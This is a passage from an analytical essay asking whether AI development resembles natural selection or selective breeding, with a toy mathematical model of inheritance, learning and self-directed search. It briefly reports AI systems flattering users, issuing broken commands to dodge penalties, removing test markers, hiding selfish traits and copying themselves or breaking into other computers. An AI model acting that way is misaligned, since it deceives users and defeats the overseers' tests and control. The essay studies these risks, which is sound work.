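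Recipes should do well by Eigen's standard because they are files, so developers can copy them exactly, save every version and change one part at a time. But using the same recipe again doesn't produce an identical model. When Itzhak and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning, the resulting models matched the originals' cognitive biases only loosely, partly because of chance. That chance variation would limit how reliably any recipe passes on such traits.

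It is also unclear how far recipes form separate lineages. Companies read the same research and hire one another's staff, so a good technique can spread to every recipe within months. Outsiders can't easily trace this, since companies keep most of their code and data private. A company could test whether its own recipes form a lineage by training several small models with its old recipe, several with its new one and several with a published recipe from the same period. If they do, the first two groups should resemble each other more than either resembles the third, even when all the models train on the same data.

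## Is this natural selection, or closer to selective breeding?

Lewontin's conditions apply to farm animals as well as wild ones. If sheep vary and lambs resemble their parents, a flock evolves whether wolves or a farmer determines which sheep have lambs. Developers usually choose which models, prompts and agents to copy, much as a farmer chooses which sheep to breed. Researchers disagree about whether this makes AI evolution safer or more predictable than evolution in the wild.

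### What Lewontin's conditions leave open

Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection because developers keep and adapt earlier designs. He thinks rapid progress doesn't interrupt this inheritance, because a year of dramatic change can contain many steps, each similar to the one before. He expects selection to favour selfish systems, meaning ones that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

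Boudry and Friederich agree that AI development meets the conditions for natural selection but consider them a minimal test. They use Godfrey-Smith's scales for comparing populations, such as how accurately individuals copy and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. They argue that AI development is far from the most Darwinian cases because designers introduce changes on purpose, ideas cross between lineages, and large redesigns replace small steps. They think it matters even more that people choose what to keep. Even if mutations are random, a breeder can produce obedient dogs by letting only obedient ones breed.

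Most of the variation in model weights will come from deliberate edits rather than copying errors, because checksums catch nearly all copying errors and developers then fine-tune or merge the files. Unintended changes are common mainly when a model makes the copy. For example, a student model may learn only part of its teacher's skill, or a model may drop details when it rewrites a prompt. Even these changes aren't random as mutations are, because repeated rewriting makes different texts more alike.

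Step size also depends on the channel. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, which fits Hendrycks's account of many small steps. A new base model starts from random weights, so the objection about large redesigns is correct for weights.

### Domesticated or feral?

Boudry and Friederich call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and copying itself. Domesticated populations can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

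Hendrycks doubts that deliberate selection can remove selfish traits. A system that understands its situation might hide them, and a developer who removes them might lose to a rival who doesn't. People may also come to depend on a system before they discover its faults.

Boudry and Friederich reply that a system which hides selfish aims must already have them. For natural selection to be the cause, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers noticing and selecting against it. The recorded lineages of public models are probably too short for that, since even the longest has fewer than 40 generations. At its fastest rate of one version every five hours, Cursor's coding model could pass 1,000 generations in about seven months, though Cursor decides which versions to release.

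### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry drew a similar distinction in *PNAS*. In their "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises from an open environment and human control erodes. One of their ecosystem examples is the Tierra experiment, where small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time, and parasites evolved among them.

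The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that AI could evolve faster than organisms because it can pass on acquired traits and improve by design. Boudry and Friederich cite design as a reason to call AI less Darwinian. The two claims are compatible, since a process can be less like natural selection and still change a population faster.

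Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with farm animals is too reassuring. Breeders selected animals for traits such as milk or fur, which don't affect whether people can control them, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. When a company publishes a model's weights, many users and competitors can copy and change them. Müller and colleagues say this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Imperfect control could make matters worse by favouring whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

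Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of people with different aims produced medieval crops and dog breeds, often without a plan, and he argues that such a variety of aims makes it less likely that every lineage will become selfish. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. He also notes that people chose the tests for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Müller and colleagues present as a step towards an ecosystem.

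*PNAS* published a shorter version of this essay as a commentary. In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people can judge complex systems only by their behaviour. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say the ability makes an ecosystem scenario possible.

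In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that breeders judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years before anyone understood genes. He also argues that a deployed model has no stake in deceiving people, since deception doesn't affect its future propagation.

That last claim is too strong. User ratings helped make GPT-4o more flattering, and Cursor's model learned to issue broken commands because they let it avoid penalties. In both cases, a model's behaviour in use affected how later versions behaved. The chess comparison is also weak, because a chess program can't change the rules by which people judge it. An agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine did something close to that when it removed the markers a test relied on.

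Boudry makes the better case about how close we are to an ecosystem. An agent that copies its files exactly can spread but can't evolve, because its copies have no heritable variation. To evolve, it would have to edit its own prompts, code or weights, pass the changes on, and keep reproducing outside human control for many generations.

### How much faster is directed improvement?

Lo and Zhao compare three kinds of evolution in a simple mathematical model. Every individual takes one of two actions, *a* or *b*. In each generation, chance determines which action works for the whole population, and only individuals that took it have offspring. Each individual inherits *f*, its probability of choosing *a*.

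If *a* works 60% of the time, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has f = 0.6. A lineage that always chose *a* would die out the first time *b* worked. Any other value of f reduces growth by

loss = p × ln(p / f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − f))

where p is the probability that *a* works. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, applied to two outcomes.

Now suppose that p changes from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already has f = 0.6, and the rest still have 0.4. The population can adapt in three ways:

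- Fixed inheritance: f never changes within a lineage, so the population adapts only as the better type replaces the other.
- Inherited learning: in each generation, the worse type closes a fraction λ of the gap between its f and 0.6, and its offspring inherit the result.
- Self-directed search: before learning, an agent makes one or more variants of itself. Each closes a random part of the gap, and the agent keeps the one that an evaluator rates best.

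| Mechanism | Long-run rate at which the loss declines | Rate in the example | Generations to cut the loss to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed inheritance | 2Δ | 0.16 | 145 |
| Inherited learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) | 0.21 | 22 |
| Self-directed search | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G | 0.82 | 6.2 |

(Here Δ is the worse type's initial loss, 0.081, and λ is 10%. G measures the average benefit of search. The agent makes one variant per generation, which closes at most half of the gap.)

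Fixed inheritance is slow mainly because the better type starts out rare. The ratio of the better type to the rest of the population grows by about 8% in a typical generation, so the better type takes about 114 generations to go from one in 10,000 to half the population. If the better behaviour were absent at the start, it would never appear, because the model leaves out mutation.

Inherited learning is faster in the long run if

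λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

which is 7.8% here. Once the worse type is rare, selection shrinks its share by about 7.8% per generation, so learning has to close the gap faster than that. Over shorter periods, learning can win even below this limit. With λ = 5%, it would cut the loss to 1% in about 45 generations, compared with 145 for selection alone.

Search always beats learning alone in this model, though each extra variant helps less than the one before. Making ten variants per generation instead of one reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9. But the model assumes that every variant is an improvement, whereas many rewrites in the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² broke the agent or failed to improve it. The order of the three mechanisms seems plausible for AI, but the differences between them may not be the same size.

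### Searching for the wrong thing

The evaluator may also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose it scores f = 0.55 highest when 0.6 is best. The agents then approach 0.55, and making more variants only gets them there sooner. Their scores keep improving, but their true loss never reaches zero.

Lo and Zhao show that natural selection can eventually correct this if some lineage has kept the right behaviour. The correction is slowest when the target is only slightly wrong. In this example, the correct lineage's advantage is about 0.005 per generation, down from 0.081. If it starts at one in 10,000, it takes roughly 1,800 generations to reach half the population, compared with 114 before.

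People can act much faster than that if they notice the problem, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But to notice it, they need evidence besides the score that produced the problem.

### Does sharing weaken selection or speed adaptation?

Boudry and Friederich argue that selection weakens when lineages share improvements. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this sharing to the spread of antibiotic resistance, where bacteria acquire useful genes from other lineages rather than through their own mutations.

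Sharing can raise the average score and also weaken later selection. Suppose two equally common families of models score 60 and 40 on a test, an average of 50. The weaker family's developers then distil the stronger model and close half the gap, raising their score to 50. The average rises to 55 without either family becoming more common, but the variance in scores falls from 100 to 25. If a model's number of derivatives rises in proportion to its score, the next round of selection between the families raises the average by only a quarter as much as it would have without sharing.

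Selection can still act on the parts that people share. When developers copy a skill file into unrelated projects, the file can spread even if the project it came from has no other descendants. A resistance gene spreads among bacteria in much the same way.

How much lineages mix also depends on the channel. Merges are rare among public models, so weights mostly pass from a single parent to its derivatives. Distillation, prompts and training recipes cross between lineages much more easily. The Mendel Gödel Machine, whose agents learn from other branches, offers some evidence from short runs that mixing speeds adaptation.

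### Does directed variation make the error threshold irrelevant?

Directed changes are more likely to help than random ones, so a lineage can tolerate more of them. But directing changes doesn't prevent earlier improvements from being lost during copying. In Lo and Zhao's model, λ allows for some loss when an individual passes on what it has just learned, but everything its ancestors learned passes on intact.

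Suppose instead that each copy loses a fraction m of all the progress made so far. If each generation closes a fraction c of the remaining gap before copying, progress levels off at

(1 − m) × c / (1 − (1 − m) × (1 − c))

In the earlier example, c is 10% for learning alone and averages 32.5% with search:

| Progress lost per copy | Final progress, learning alone | Final progress, with search |
|---|---|---|
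| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 47% | 75% |
| 50% | 9% | 25% |

Search raises the limit but doesn't remove it. Distillation lost at least half of the teacher's advantage in the experiments described earlier, so even well-directed improvements would soon level off if distillation were the only way to pass them on. Exact copies of weights or code lose nothing, and the remaining danger is a harmful edit that tests miss.

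### Who controls copying now?

Darwin described "unconscious selection", a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection in which people change a breed without meaning to, by favouring the animals they like. Some AI channels are closer to this than to a planned breeding programme.

| Channel | Who or what chooses what to copy | Main source of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | The owner, or anyone once the weights are public | Quantisation software |
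| Fine-tuning and adapters | Developers | Training on data that developers choose |
| Merging | Developers, or a search program that uses their tests | Merging software |
| Distillation | The student's developer, sometimes against the wishes of the teacher's owner | Training, including unintended losses |
| Self-training | A filter that the developer sets up | The model's varied answers |
| Traces of deployment | Users, website owners and AI companies, without a common plan | Models and people who write or edit text |
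| Prompts and instruction files | Mostly people | People, or models that rewrite the text |
| Self-editing scaffolds | A program that follows researchers' rules | The agents themselves |

Selective breeding describes most of these channels better than natural selection does, because people either choose what to copy or set the rules for choosing. Traces of deployment are the clearest case of unconscious selection, since nobody decides which AI-written phrases spread across the web.

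Control can also weaken without an agent escaping. A company can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. In self-training by majority vote, the developer starts the process, but the model's most common answer is treated as correct.

Rana and Singh would make the distinction between breeder and ecosystem measurable by checking whether an agent system can start new copies of itself, keep changes to its prompts, memory or code, and produce new variants. They would also check whether any pressures favour some variants and whether the system has access to outside computers or institutions. The Darwin Gödel Machine has heritable code, new variants and selection by test score, but its agents don't control which of them reproduce.

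Their proposed rules would stop agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision. Developers of high-impact agents would also have to record the ancestry of prompts, memories, adapters and merges. Few public models have such records.
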